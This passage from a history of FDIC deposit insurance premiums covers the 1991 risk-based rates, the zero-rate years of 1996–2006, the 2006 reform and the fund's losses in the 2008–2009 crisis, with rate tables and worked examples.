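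The chapter compares premiums with capital rules. A premium can rise gradually with risk, whereas a bank either meets a capital rule or breaks it. A bank temporarily short of capital could also pay a higher premium if that cost less than raising capital in a hurry. A published premium formula would expose the insurer's judgement of risk to regular criticism.

Much of the chapter concerns the difficulties of setting premiums by risk. Banks specialise in lending to borrowers about whom outsiders know little, so an insurer will usually know less about a bank's risks than the bank does. Trouble also shows up in financial data mainly after it has begun. One FDIC model, using December 1983 figures, labelled about 20 percent of banks as high-risk. That group included about 90 percent of the banks that failed in 1984, but only about 60 percent of those that failed in 1985.

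Estimates based on stock prices differed even on the average premium. One study valued the insurance of large banking companies at about a quarter of a basis point in 1986. Another put it at roughly 8 basis points in 1983, partly because it assumed that regulators would be slower to close failing banks. The chapter also concedes that, because bank failures come in waves, even 57 years of loss experience could not show with much certainty whether premiums were high enough.

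Premiums that rose only after a bank's loans had gone bad would also burden the banks least able to pay them. The economists Robert Avery, Gerald Hanweck and Myron Kwast suggested collecting part of the charge later, if the bank recovered, but acknowledged that this would weaken healthy banks' incentive to stay safe. The chapter favours fairly modest penalties for banks already in difficulty. It accepts that a late penalty can still deter, since a bank that expects to pay more for bad loans has a reason to avoid making them.

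If premiums depended on examiners' ratings, banks might become less open with examiners. Depositors might also run from the worst-rated banks if the ratings leaked.

About 25 of the public comments the Treasury received dealt with risk-based premiums. Most favoured the idea in principle, but many of the more detailed ones called it impractical or impossible. Some suggested higher capital requirements instead, or a system in which private insurers or the banks shared the risk.

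The chapter estimated that the bank fund had ended 1990 with $9 billion, but the final figure was $4.0 billion. By the end of 1991 the fund was insolvent, and Congress had ordered the FDIC to charge banks according to risk.

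## The first risk-based premiums, 1991–1995

The FDIC Improvement Act of 1991 (*Public Law 102-242*) gave the FDIC until January 1, 1994 to start basing each bank's premium on the probability that the bank would cost the insurance fund money, the likely size of the loss, and the fund's need for revenue. In judging the probability, the FDIC had to consider what kinds of assets and debts a bank had and how concentrated they were, plus anything else it thought relevant. Congress left most of the design to the agency.

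The law was strictest about raising revenue, though the need for revenue has little to do with how risky a particular bank is. Until the fund's reserve ratio reached 1.25 percent, premiums had to raise at least as much as a flat rate of 23 basis points would have. If the FDIC could not reach that target within a year, it had to publish a schedule for reaching it within 15 years. The target was roughly the fund's average reserve ratio before 1980, as Feldman explains in *A brief history of reserves and premiums* (1998).

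The law set no maximum rate for risky banks. The FDIC could set one while the fund was below its target, but it had to be at least 10 basis points above the average rate. The following September, the FDIC (1992) chose a top rate less than 6 basis points above the average it expected, so Congress had apparently allowed a wider range of rates than the agency wanted.

### Nine premium rates

The new premiums took effect on January 1, 1993, a year early. The FDIC first sorted banks into three groups by capital. A well capitalized bank needed core capital of at least 5 percent of its total assets and 6 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and total capital of at least 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets. For an adequately capitalized bank, the three minimums were 4, 4 and 8 percent. All other banks went into the bottom group. The FDIC then divided each group into three according to how risky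 it judged the banks to be, relying heavily on their CAMELS ratings.

Each cell below gives the annual premium rate in basis points, followed by the share of banks that failed within five years.

| Capital | Column A (rating of 1 or 2) | Column B (rating of 3) | Column C (rating of 4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (well capitalized) | 23 (0.77%) | 26 (2.67%) | 29 (6.78%) |
| Row 2 (adequately capitalized) | 26 (2.03%) | 29 (5.51%) | 30 (14.43%) |
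| Row 3 (all other banks) | 29 (2.30%) | 30 (7.10%) | 31 (28.84%) |

Garnett and colleagues explain that the FDIC calculated the failure rates some years later. It took banks from each quarter between 1985 and 2000, assigned them to the cells they were in or would have been in, and counted how many failed in the next five years.

Two hypothetical banks each have $1.1 billion of assets and $1 billion of domestic deposits. The sound bank has $77 million of core capital, or 7 percent of its assets, passes the other two capital tests and has a CAMELS rating of 2, so it falls in cell 1A and pays $2.3 million a year. The weak bank has $38 million of core capital, about 3.5 percent of its assets, and a rating of 4, so it falls in cell 3C and pays $3.1 million.

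The FDIC wanted weak banks to pay lower premiums as soon as they raised their capital. This bank would need about $6 million more capital to reach the middle row, where its rate would be 30 basis points. It would then save $100,000 a year, a return of less than 2 percent on the new capital. Supervisors could give it a much stronger reason to raise capital. Under the 1991 law, a bank whose capital fell below 2 percent of its assets faced closure if it did not recover within 90 days, according to the FDIC's *A Remarkable Turnaround*.

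### How far the rates were from fair

Banks in the riskiest cell failed about 37 times as often as banks in the safest, but their premium rate was only about 1.35 times as high. This comparison exaggerates the mispricing, because every bank was also paying to refill the fund.

Suppose a failure costs the fund 20 percent of the bank's deposits, as in the earlier example of a fair premium, and failures are spread evenly over the five years. The expected loss for the safest cell is then 0.77 percent divided by five, times 20 percent, or about 3 basis points a year. The other 20 basis points that those banks paid went towards rebuilding the fund. The table shows what some other banks would have owed if every bank had paid 20 basis points on top of its own expected loss.

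| Cell | Expected loss | Expected loss plus 20 | Rate charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 3 | 23 | 23 |
| 1B | 11 | 31 | 26 |
| 2B | 22 | 42 | 29 |
| 1C | 27 | 47 | 29 |
| 3C | 115 | 135 | 31 |

On these figures the riskiest banks should have paid about six times as much as the safest, not 37 times.

The 20 percent figure is an assumption, and the true figure probably varied by cell. The failure rates are based on the number of banks rather than dollars, so a small bank counts as much as a large one. Congress had told the FDIC to consider the likely size of a loss, but the nine cells reflected that size mainly through capital.

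A more careful estimate came from a 1994 study by Gary Fissel of the FDIC. The FDIC (1995) cited the study when it reconsidered its rates. Fissel estimated how long each bank that existed at the start of 1993 was likely to survive, then calculated the annual premium that would cover the cost of its eventual failure. Fissel put the fair gap between the safest and riskiest cells on the order of 100 basis points, while the actual gap was 8.

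### Would a fair premium have sunk weak banks?

The FDIC had two main reasons for keeping the range so narrow. The first was that it needed to rebuild the fund. In September 1992 it expected the safest cell to contain about 75 percent of banks and 51 percent of the deposits on which banks paid premiums, so it could not raise enough money without setting a high rate for those banks. This does not explain why the highest rate was so low, since charging risky banks more would have brought in more money, at least as long as they survived.

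The other reason was that a fair premium might cause a weak bank to fail. The FDIC's *A Study of the Desirability and Feasibility of a Risk-Based Deposit Insurance* (1990) had warned that higher premiums for troubled banks might add to the fund's losses. A private insurer can turn away a customer it considers too risky, but the FDIC was a public agency and these banks' only federal insurer, so it was reluctant to impose a charge that might make them fail.

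A rough calculation suggests that the FDIC's fear was realistic for a bank in the condition of the weak bank above. If that bank paid 100 basis points more than the sound bank, its premium would be $12.3 million a year instead of $3.1 million. In 1991 the banking industry earned 0.53 percent on its assets, which for a bank of this size would be about $5.8 million. The extra $9.2 million would exceed that profit, and a bank with a rating of 4 was probably earning less than average. If the bank otherwise broke even, the extra charge would reduce its capital from $38 million to the closure threshold, about $22 million, in less than two years.

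It is less clear that the fund would have lost money. Of 100 banks like the weak one, about 29 would fail within five years at the rate the FDIC actually charged. Charging each of the 100 another $9.2 million a year would raise at most $4.6 billion over that time, enough to cover 23 more failures at $200 million each. So the fund would lose money if the higher premium caused more than 23 of the other 71 banks to fail, or roughly a third. If regulators closed the additional banks early enough to halve the cost of each failure, that threshold would rise to 46.

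The argument also applies to very few banks. The FDIC expected only about 220, or 2 percent of the total, to be in the riskiest cell when the system started. Many more were in the middle cells, and most of those could have paid more without much danger. A well capitalized bank with a rating of 3 paid 3 basis points more than the safest banks, but the estimates above suggest a gap of about 8. On $1 billion of deposits, the extra 5 basis points come to $500,000 a year. A bank with $1.1 billion of assets would need at least $55 million of core capital to count as well capitalized, so it could probably afford the increase.

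But the FDIC could not raise the middle rates much without also raising the top one. Otherwise a bank could have lowered its premium by becoming weaker. Protecting the weakest banks therefore limited what the agency could charge all the others.

The first proposal, which the FDIC (1992) published in May of that year, had an even narrower range of 25 to 31 basis points. The final version widened the range only by charging the safest banks less. Staff expected to recommend a wider range for the permanent system due in 1994, and 75 of the 96 commenters who addressed the question wanted one. The FDIC's board agreed in principle but kept the same rates because of the burden a wider range would put on weak banks.

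### Designs the FDIC turned down

Some commenters wanted premiums to depend only on objective measures. The FDIC had developed one in its 1990 study, which corrected a bank's capital for loan losses it had not yet provided for:

adjusted capital ratio = (capital − (target reserves − actual reserves)) ÷ total assets

Reserves here are a bank's allowance for bad loans. The target is the amount of its troubled loans it will probably have to write off. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets, $50 million of capital and $60 million of troubled loans, of which it will probably lose half. Its target is $30 million, but it has only $10 million in reserves. Subtracting the $20 million shortfall from its capital leaves adjusted capital of $30 million, or 3 percent of assets instead of 5.

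The FDIC trusted examiners more than any such formula, partly because examiners could judge things like a bank's lending standards. But the agency did not want to rely on examiners alone, because a capital ratio gave a weak bank a clear target. It could also consider other evidence when it placed a bank in a cell.

The later failure rates support the use of examiners' ratings. Among well capitalized banks, those rated 4 or 5 failed nearly nine times as often as those rated 1 or 2. Among banks with the best ratings, those in the bottom capital group failed only three times as often as those in the top one. Yet the FDIC charged the weaker group in each comparison (cells 1C and 3A) the same 29 basis points. The failure rate for 3A is not very reliable, however, because hardly any banks had both a good rating and too little capital.

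The 1991 law also let the FDIC buy private reinsurance for up to 10 percent of any loss on a bank and base the bank's premium on what the reinsurer charged, but the nine-cell system did not use reinsurers' prices. A 1990 Senate bill would have based the whole pricing system for large banks on them.

About three-quarters of banks were in a single cell, so the agency considered a class with lower premiums for the very safest. In December, the FDIC (1992) sought comment on one definition, under which a bank could qualify if the FDIC judged its risk to be minimal and either its certificates of deposit had a AAA rating or its capital ratios were 50 percent above the well capitalized minimums. The agency received 108 letters on the subject. Most commenters favoured such a class but disagreed about which banks should qualify. Several objected to debt ratings in particular, because rating firms have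 different incentives and information from the FDIC's, and the agency decided against using them. A discount for the safest banks would also have raised premiums for all the others, including the weak banks the FDIC was trying to protect, so the agency dropped the idea.

Another option was to add more cells, with smaller steps between rates, so that a bank would lose less money if the FDIC put it in the wrong cell. Most commenters preferred to keep nine cells.

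The 1991 law also allowed separate systems for large and small banks. The FDIC did not want to charge banks different premiums based on size if they had the same capital ratios and ratings, and most commenters agreed. The FDIC was assuming that these measures worked equally well for large and small banks. By the end of the decade it was having doubts, because large banks and their supervisors measured risk differently from small banks and theirs.

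### Why the ratings stayed secret

Examiners' ratings were confidential, but a bank's premium could reveal its rating. Anyone who knew that a bank paid 31 basis points would know that it was short of capital and had a rating of 4 or 5. In May 1992 the FDIC asked for comments on whether to keep its risk assessments secret, and the final rules restricted disclosure of each bank's cell.

Secrecy reduced one danger raised in the Treasury's chapter, that depositors would run from the worst-rated banks. It did not address the other, that banks would be less open with examiners if a bad rating cost them money. But the range of premiums was so narrow that banks had little to gain by hiding problems. For a well capitalized bank with $1 billion of deposits, the worst possible rating added only $600,000 a year to its premium.

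Outsiders could not check the FDIC's judgement of a particular bank. They could see the nine rates and work out the bank's capital group from its published accounts, but they could not see which supervisory group the FDIC had put it in. Banks could appeal if they thought the FDIC had misclassified them.

### The wider range of 1995

The fund recovered much faster than the FDIC had planned. Under a schedule from May 1993, the reserve ratio was supposed to reach 0.15 percent by the middle of 1995 and 1.25 percent in 2002. It reached 1.25 percent in May 1995. Higher premiums, record bank profits, and the reversal of charges for failures that never happened all contributed. By then nearly 92 percent of banks were in the safest cell, and the average premium rate was 23.2 basis points, so the system was almost a flat rate again.

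Once the fund reached its target, the FDIC no longer had to raise 23 basis points' worth of revenue. It had already acknowledged that bankers, scholars and regulators widely considered the 8-point range too narrow. It proposed cutting the rate for the safest banks to 4 basis points and leaving the rate for the riskiest at 31, and it adopted this plan with minor changes. From June 1, 1995, the sound bank's premium fell from $2.3 million to $400,000, while the weak bank still paid $3.1 million.

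The riskiest banks now paid nearly eight times the rate of the safest, though no more than they had paid before. The average rate fell to 4.4 basis points, slightly above the fund's average annual losses over the previous 60 years. Seven months later, the FDIC cut the rate for the safest banks to zero.

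## The years when most banks paid nothing, 1996–2006

The FDIC cut the safest banks' rate to zero because its fund had passed 1.25 percent of insured deposits, the level the law required the agency to maintain.

### Where the 1.25 percent target came from

A 1980 law first tied premiums to the reserve ratio by requiring the FDIC to adjust banks' rebates to keep the ratio between 1.1 and 1.4 percent. In 1989, as Feldman recounts, Congress made the midpoint, 1.25 percent, the official target because it was close to the fund's earlier average. But a past average is a weak guide to how much a fund needs. The ratio was 1.24 percent in 1981, and ten years later the fund was insolvent.

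The 1.25 percent average may also have been wrong. Ken Thomas, a banking specialist who testified on deposit insurance in 1995 and 2000, wrote in American Banker that the true figure was 1.425 percent and that the error dated from the 1980 law. The yearly ratios in the FDIC's *Assessments* (1995), the rule that introduced the 4-basis-point rate, partly support him. They average 1.34 percent from 1950 to 1979 and 1.25 percent only from 1965 to 1979, and the ratio was much higher in the early 1940s. On the roughly $1.95 trillion that the bank fund insured in 1996, the difference between 1.25 and 1.425 percent is about $3.4 billion.

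The wording of the 1991 law turned the target into a ceiling. Once the fund reached 1.25 percent, the FDIC had to set premiums to "maintain" it there. The agency could choose a higher target for any year in which it saw a significant risk of substantial future losses, but as of December 1996 it had never done so, according to the FDIC's *Assessments* (1996). Such a risk is hard to demonstrate when few banks are failing. The 1991 law had also ended rebates, so the FDIC could return money to banks only by charging them less. In a year with few failures, interest on the fund's investments more than covered its costs, so the ratio could rise even if banks paid nothing.

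### How the FDIC reached zero

Most banks wanted the FDIC to treat its 1.25 percent target as a ceiling. When the FDIC proposed its scale of 4 to 31 basis points in early 1995, all but 13 of the 864 commenters who addressed the target's meaning said that it was an exact figure or a maximum, and that anything above it belonged to the banks.

The American Bankers Association wanted a rate of zero. It argued that the FDIC could not charge any bank, however risky, when the fund needed no money. It said risky banks would still have a reason to improve because they could not know when charges would resume. The Independent Bankers Association of America wanted the safest banks to pay 2 basis points. Thrifts, whose fund was still far below its target, objected to a cut that would leave them paying much more than banks. An advisory committee for the thrift fund wanted the FDIC to link any cut to a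 plan for that fund. The Center for Study of Responsive Law, a public-interest group, wanted the bank fund's reserve ratio to be at least 1.25 percent and to average 1.63 percent.

The FDIC's board adopted the 4-to-31-basis-point scale in August and rejected the idea that it should look only six months ahead. By its calculations, an average premium of about 4.5 basis points would have balanced the fund's income and costs from 1950 to 1980. The figure was 13 basis points for 1980 to 1994 and 7 for the whole period. The board chose the low end of this range, partly because regulators could now close failing banks sooner.

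The board also considered charging banks for losses as they occurred, and called this approach seriously flawed. In 1991 these charges would have taken most of banks' profits. The board expected that in a crisis the FDIC would come under considerable pressure to charge less, and that the fund would then fall short anyway.

The same rule let the board move all rates together by up to 5 basis points without asking for public comment. Three months later, on November 14, 1995, the board used this power to lower every rate by 4 basis points from January, according to the FDIC's *Assessments; Adjustment of Assessment Rate Schedule for BIF-Assessable Deposits* (1995). Each cell below gives the new annual rate in basis points, followed by the number of commercial banks in the cell at the end of 2000. The counts come from economist George Kaufman's *FDIC Reform*, a 2002 paper for the Cato Institute.

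| Capital | Rating of 1 or 2 | Rating of 3 | Rating of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 0 (7,965) | 3 (383) | 17 (55) |
| Adequately capitalized | 3 (157) | 10 (15) | 24 (7) |
| All other banks | 10 (3) | 24 (2) | 27 (4) |

In 1996 a bank in the safest cell still owed a legal minimum of $2,000 a year. The average rate fell to 0.43 basis points, the lowest in the agency's history. In a press release (FDIC, 1995), FDIC chairman Ricki Helfer said that 4 to 5 basis points was still the right long-run average, but justified the lower rate by describing the high premiums of recent years as "prepaid insurance."

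The board admitted to doubts about the zero rate. The rate implied that the best-rated banks posed almost no risk, yet nearly 35 percent of the institutions that failed between 1980 and 1994 had held one of the top two ratings two years earlier, and about 55 percent had held one three years earlier. A bank with $10 billion of deposits would pay the same $2,000 as a bank with $10 million, and new banks would get insurance without having paid for it in advance. The board went ahead because banks were healthy, it expected few losses, and the law required it to hold the fund at its target.

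### What Congress added in 1996

The Deposit Insurance Funds Act became law on September 30, 1996. It barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalized banks rated 1 or 2 while the fund was at or above 1.25 percent.

Accounts differ on whether the act or the zero rate came first. Garnett and colleagues write that the FDIC lowered its rates to the 0-to-27 scale after Congress passed the act, but they also date the new scale from January 1, 1996, nine months before the act. The board's resolution of November 1995 shows that the zero rate came first. The FDIC adopted it on its own, under the 1991 law and under pressure from the banks. Congress then took away the board's freedom to reverse that decision. Until the act, the board reviewed rates every six months and could have argued again, as it had in August 1995, that safe banks should pay something.

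The act also dealt with the thrift fund. In mid-1995 that fund held only 0.37 percent of the deposits it insured, and about $790 million a year of thrifts' premiums went to pay interest on bonds from the rescue of the old thrift insurer, according to the FDIC. In early 1996, a sound thrift with $1 billion of deposits paid $2.3 million a year, while a sound bank of the same size paid $2,000. Thrifts therefore had a strong reason to move deposits into the bank fund. The act imposed a special assessment of 65.7 basis points on deposits in the thrift fund, or about $6.6 million for a thrift with $1 billion of deposits. The assessment brought the fund to its target, and in December the FDIC cut thrifts' rates too.

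Congress also abolished the $2,000 minimum, so from 1997 about 95 percent of banks and thrifts paid nothing for deposit insurance. They still paid a separate flat charge towards the interest on the thrift bonds.

### Free insurance for new and growing banks

Kaufman's figures imply that commercial banks together were paying only about $42 million a year in premiums at the end of 2000, on deposits of $3.3 trillion. The few banks outside the safest cell paid all of these premiums.

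Risk still varied a good deal within the safest cell. The FDIC's *Options Paper August 2000* (2000) reported that, since 1984, banks rated 2 had failed within five years more than two and a half times as often as banks rated 1. Neither group paid anything. A bank could also take in more insured deposits without paying more. One bank increased its insured deposits from $19 million to $1.2 billion between 1995 and 1999. Another, whose insured deposits fell from $763 million to $423 million, had paid considerably more in premiums over the decade.

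By March 2000, 844 banks and thrifts had opened since the funds reached their targets, and most had never paid a premium. They held more than $44 billion of insured deposits. Keeping the reserve ratio at 1.25 percent on those deposits required $550 million, which had to come from money other banks had paid in or the interest on it. In 2005 the FDIC's chairman, Donald Powell, told Congress that more than 1,100 new banks had insurance on $262 billion of deposits and had paid nothing for it.

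Some of the new deposits came from securities firms. Kaufman names Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley Dean Witter, which moved customers' money from uninsured money market funds into insured accounts at banks they owned. In early 2000, the press reported that one firm might move as much as $100 billion. The FDIC calculated that this would lower the bank fund's reserve ratio by 5 basis points even if no bank failed. If such growth pushed the fund below its target, every bank would have to help refill it. By 2006 insured deposits had outgrown the fund enough to lower the reserve ratio to 1.21 percent.

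### What 4 basis points would have raised

The table shows what the safest banks would have paid if their late-1995 rate of 4 basis points had stayed in force. It uses the deposits Kaufman lists for commercial banks in the safest cell. The figures are for the end of each year, except in 2001.

| Year | Deposits (billions) | Premiums at 4 basis points (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $2,591.0 | $1.04 |
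| 1997 | $2,741.1 | $1.10 |
| 1998 | $2,931.7 | $1.17 |
| 1999 | $2,946.5 | $1.18 |
| 2000 | $3,230.1 | $1.29 |
| 2001 (September) | $3,351.2 | $1.34 |
| Total | | $7.12 |

In November 1995, the FDIC estimated that the cut would save banks about $946 million a year, close to the figure for 1996. Kaufman's series stops in 2001. The five years from 2002 to 2006 would have added $6.7 billion if deposits in the safest cell had stayed at their 2001 level, or $7.8 billion if they had grown by 5 percent a year, roughly their earlier pace. The FDIC therefore gave up about $14 billion to $15 billion over 11 years, before interest.

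By March 2000 the extra premiums would have come to about $4.8 billion, enough to raise the bank fund's ratio from 1.35 percent to roughly 1.56 percent. But the FDIC might not have been able to keep the money. A fund of $1 billion had been enough to win banks a rebate in 1950, and a ratio so far above the target would probably have led them to demand another.

### The case for charging after losses

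Kaufman thought the zero rate did little harm because the 1991 law had changed who bore the losses. If failures pushed the fund below its target, the surviving banks had to refill it, with no limit on what they paid. Taxpayers would be at risk only after losses had used up the whole banking industry's capital.

Under this rule the size of the fund hardly mattered. Suppose banks have $1 trillion of insured deposits and a fund of exactly $12.5 billion, and failures cost the fund $3 billion. The surviving banks must then pay in $3 billion to restore it. If the target were 10 percent and the fund held $100 billion, they would still have to pay in $3 billion. The fund could cover a loss for a few months and earn interest, but banks could never draw it down for long. Kaufman concluded that making banks add to the fund whenever deposits grew was in effect a tax on them.

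He also argued that it was easier to set the total charge correctly after a loss. A bank that regulators close while it still has some capital costs the fund nothing, so the FDIC's losses depend on how quickly it and other regulators act. To set a fair premium in advance, the FDIC would have to predict regulators' behaviour as well as the bank's. After a failure, it knows the cost and only has to divide it among banks.

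Banks that expect to pay for one another's failures also have an incentive to watch one another and to press regulators to close weak banks early. This incentive was stronger because premiums would return to 23 basis points if the fund did not recover within a year. Kaufman cites World Bank studies of many countries that found banking systems were less fragile where private banks paid for deposit insurance after losses. Friedman's proposal for AI developers relies on the same incentive.

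The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee's *Deposit Insurance Reform Options* (2000) applies this reasoning to new banks. The committee, a group of independent banking experts that Kaufman co-chaired, saw nothing unfair in letting new banks join for free, since they would share the cost of any later failure. It agreed that older banks should not have to top up the fund when newcomers brought in deposits, and proposed letting the ratio fall below 1.25 percent in such cases. The roughly $40 billion already in the two funds could then help spread the cost of a large loss over several years. The committee could not agree on how to divide losses among banks. The options included dividing them by each bank's deposits, its cell in the FDIC's table, or the interest rate investors demanded on its debt.

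Kaufman conceded the familiar objection that the failed bank does not pay for its own failure, so the system does less to discourage recklessness. He also accepted that banks in a large and varied group would find it harder to police one another, and suggested splitting them into smaller pools, perhaps by regulator.

Ellis, by contrast, expects an insurer without money on hand to delay closing banks, as the thrift insurer did in the 1980s. Kaufman could reply that the law had limited what that insurer could charge the surviving thrifts, so they were not liable for the full cost of delay.

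His case depends on the FDIC collecting the money in a crisis. The evidence from the early 1990s is mixed. Banks paid 23 basis points and none is known to have failed as a direct result, but the FDIC noted that the industry was already recovering strongly. The strict rule was never tested by a large wave of failures, because few banks failed in the following decade and Congress replaced the system in 2006, before the losses that began in 2008.

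### Premium swings and the FDIC's proposals

Shaffer (1997), then an economist at the Philadelphia Fed, warned in *Deposit Insurance Pricing* that premiums would jump from zero to a high rate as soon as banks ran into trouble. Shaffer also tried to estimate what these swings cost. Kaufman agreed that premiums would jump, but pointed out that private insurers also raise their prices after large losses.

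If banks had to cover the FDIC's losses each year, their profits would vary more, and their shareholders would want a higher return to make up for the risk. Based on losses from 1934 to 1995, Shaffer estimated the extra return at about a third of a percentage point, or $1.2 billion a year for the industry. Using only the years since 1980 raised the estimate to $4.4 billion. These figures depend heavily on how much investors dislike risk, which Shaffer estimated from research on the stock market.

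Shaffer proposed charging a steady average premium of 9 to 15 basis points and letting the fund rise in good times and fall in bad ones. The fund might occasionally go below zero and need a government loan, which banks would repay through later premiums. A premium of 9 basis points on the deposits in the table above would have raised about $16 billion from 1996 to 2001, instead of $7.1 billion. Shaffer argued that even if the steady rate turned out to be 4 basis points too high, banks would be no worse off than under premiums that swung up and down.

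Shaffer took seriously the argument that banks would police one another, but doubted that they could do it well when there were more than 9,000 of them across the country. Most failures had been among small banks, which are the hardest for other banks to watch.

By 2000 the FDIC wanted to change the system. Its options paper said pricing had become "a penalty system for the few, rather than a priced service for all." The bank fund was then only $2.3 billion above its target, and losses had exceeded that surplus in every year from 1988 to 1992. The agency estimated that in a bad period premiums could reduce banks' pre-tax income by almost $9 billion and lending by more than $65 billion.

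One option was to charge every bank the loss the FDIC expected from insuring it. The consulting firm Oliver, Wyman & Company advised the FDIC to grade banks much as banks grade their own borrowers, with each grade tied to a probability of failure. A simpler option was to charge banks that examiners rated 2 more than banks they rated 1. But examiners visited most banks only every 18 months, so a rating could be out of date, and banks would have more reason to dispute it. The FDIC also looked at Canada, whose insurer sorted banks into four categories and doubled the premium from each category to the next. A Canadian bank that withheld the information needed to score it went into the worst category.

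In 2001 the FDIC recommended charging all banks according to risk, however large the fund was, and replacing the hard target with one that let the fund absorb some losses. It also wanted to bring back rebates, based on each bank's past payments so that new banks would not share in money they had never contributed. Kaufman opposed giving the agency more time to refill the fund, because a longer delay would make a taxpayer rescue more likely. Congress considered several versions of the reform before passing one in February 2006, and the zero rate lasted until the end of that year.

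## The emptying and rebuilding of the fund, 2006–2018

The Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Act, which became law on February 8, 2006, let the FDIC charge every bank again, no matter how full the fund was. Each year the agency could set a target reserve ratio between 1.15 and 1.50 percent. Congress wanted the fund to grow in good times so that premiums would not have to rise sharply in bad ones, but two concessions to banks in the same act limited its growth.

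One was a rule on dividends. If the reserve ratio ended a year above 1.35 percent, the FDIC had to pay banks half of the excess, and it had to return everything above 1.50 percent. It could suspend dividends only temporarily, and only when it saw a significant risk of high losses. The FDIC never paid a dividend under this rule because the ratio never reached 1.35 percent while it was in force. Still, the rule capped how large the fund could become.

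The other concession was a credit for banks that had helped rebuild the insurance funds in the early and mid-1990s. The credits totaled $4.7 billion, or 10.5 basis points of the industry's premium base, according to the FDIC's *One-Time Assessment Credit* (2006). Each bank's share depended on its premium base at the end of 1996. A bank with $1 billion of deposits then would have received roughly $1.4 million, enough to pay the lowest new rate for nearly three years if its deposits had not grown. Banks that had opened since 1996 got nothing, which partly answered the complaint that new banks had been insured for free.

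### The rates of 2007

The FDIC merged its nine cells into four risk categories. The table gives annual rates in basis points of domestic deposits, including two later changes.

| Category | Banks in it | 2007–2008 | January–March 2009 | From April 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | well capitalized, rated 1 or 2 | 5–7 | 12–14 | 12–16 |
| II | others rated 1 to 3 with adequate capital | 10 | 17 | 22 |
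| III | rated 1 to 3 but short of capital, or rated 4 or 5 with adequate capital | 28 | 35 | 32 |
| IV | rated 4 or 5 and short of capital | 43 | 50 | 45 |

A sound bank with $1 billion of deposits now owed between $500,000 and $700,000 a year, and a bank of the same size in the worst category owed $4.3 million. About 95 percent of banks were in Category I. Some bankers wanted the FDIC to narrow or drop the 2-point range within that category, arguing that the new method was untested. The FDIC kept the range, although it acknowledged that past losses supported a wider one.

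In 2007 banks owed $3.7 billion in premiums but covered $3.1 billion of that with credits, so their effective rate was less than 1 basis point. Insured deposits grew by about 3 percent, and the reserve ratio rose from 1.21 to 1.22 percent. Without the credits it would have been about 1.29 percent.

The Congressional Research Service (2018) says the fund was at its statutory limit before the crisis, though it was slightly below the FDIC's own target of 1.25 percent. No banks failed in 2005 or 2006, and only three failed in 2007.

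### Two years of losses

The fund fell from $52.8 billion at the end of March 2008 to $45.2 billion three months later, mostly because the FDIC had set aside money for banks it expected to fail. The largest was IndyMac, a mortgage lender with about $30 billion of assets, which closed in July. The yearly figures below come from the FDIC's *2009 Annual Report* and the agency's history of the crisis. The charge for losses covers both actual and expected failures.

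| Year | Failures | Effective rate (basis points) | Charge for losses (billions) | Fund at year end (billions) | Reserve ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3 | 0.9 | $0.1 | $52.4 | 1.22% |
| 2008 | 25 | 4.2 | $41.8 | $17.3 | 0.36% |
| 2009 | 140 | 23.3 | $57.7 | −$20.9 | −0.39% |

The FDIC repeatedly underestimated its coming losses. In February 2009 it projected losses of about $65 billion over five years, and it raised that projection to $70 billion by May and $100 billion by September. Bank failures peaked at 157 in 2010.

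### How a fund below zero can pay depositors

The fund's balance is its assets minus its liabilities, which include a reserve for the expected cost of future bank failures. Suppose a deposit insurer has $10 billion in cash and expects failures over the next year to cost it $12 billion. It records the $12 billion as a liability immediately, so its balance is minus $2 billion, but it still has the $10 billion to pay depositors when banks fail.

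At the end of 2009 the FDIC's reserve for expected failures was $44.0 billion. Without it, the fund would have had a positive balance of about $23 billion. The fund also held nearly $60 billion in unrestricted cash and Treasury securities, according to the balance sheet in the FDIC's *2009 Annual Report*.

Most of that cash had arrived on December 30. Earlier in the year the fund had been running short of cash even while its balance was positive, because more and more of its money was tied up in failed banks' unsold assets. In June 2008 the fund had about $55 billion of assets, nearly all in cash or securities it could easily sell. A year later it had almost $65 billion, but only about $22 billion was in cash or such securities, according to *Special Assessment, Restoration Plan and Proposal for Maintaining Fund Liquidity* (Murton 2009), a memo to the FDIC's board from its head of research.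 (The agency's later history puts the liquid amount at a little under $30 billion.) Murton expected that, starting in the first quarter of 2010, the FDIC would need more cash than it had.

The FDIC therefore had two problems, a falling balance and a shortage of cash, and solving one did not necessarily solve the other.

### Higher premiums in a recession

The 2006 act required the FDIC to adopt a restoration plan if the reserve ratio fell below 1.15 percent, which happened in June 2008. The FDIC had five years to raise the ratio back to that level, or longer in extraordinary circumstances. It adopted a plan that October and extended the deadline to seven years in February 2009. Congress then changed the standard period to eight years, and the FDIC extended its plan again. Each extension let the agency spread the cost to banks over more years.

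The plan began by raising every bank's rate by 7 basis points from January 2009, which cost a bank with $1 billion of deposits $175,000 a quarter. Because the increase was uniform, it made premiums less sensitive to risk. The lowest rate more than doubled, from 5 basis points to 12, while the highest rose by only a sixth, from 43 to 50. In April the FDIC replaced these rates with a schedule that also adjusted for how a bank funded itself. A bank paid more, for example, if it relied heavily on secured debt, which leaves fewer assets to repay the FDIC when the bank fails. With all the adjustments, rates could range from 7 to 77.5 basis points.

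This was not enough to keep the fund above zero, so in February 2009 the FDIC announced a special assessment of 20 basis points of deposits, which would have raised about $15 billion. It received more than 14,000 comments, most warning that the charge could do serious harm in a recession. In May it settled on 5 basis points of a bank's assets minus its core capital, capped at 10 basis points of deposits. A sound bank with $1.1 billion of assets, $77 million of core capital and $1 billion of deposits would have paid about $510,000 instead of $2 million. The industry paid $5.5 billion in total.

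The FDIC could afford the cut mainly because Congress had just enlarged its credit line at the Treasury, temporarily to as much as $500 billion, so the fund needed less of a cushion. Fees on bank debt that the FDIC had guaranteed during the crisis also helped.

The special assessment took no account of risk. Many commenters thought that healthy, well-run banks should pay less, while some trade groups wanted to spare weak banks so that as many as possible would survive to share the bill. The FDIC replied in the Federal Register (*Special Assessments*, 2009) that the charge was meant to rebuild the fund, not to reflect the risk of failure, and that a risk-based charge would be too large for the riskiest banks. It had given much the same reason for the narrow range of rates in 1993. It also told examiners to ignore the payment when they rated banks. Otherwise the charge might have weakened a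 bank's results, lowered its rating and so raised its regular premium.

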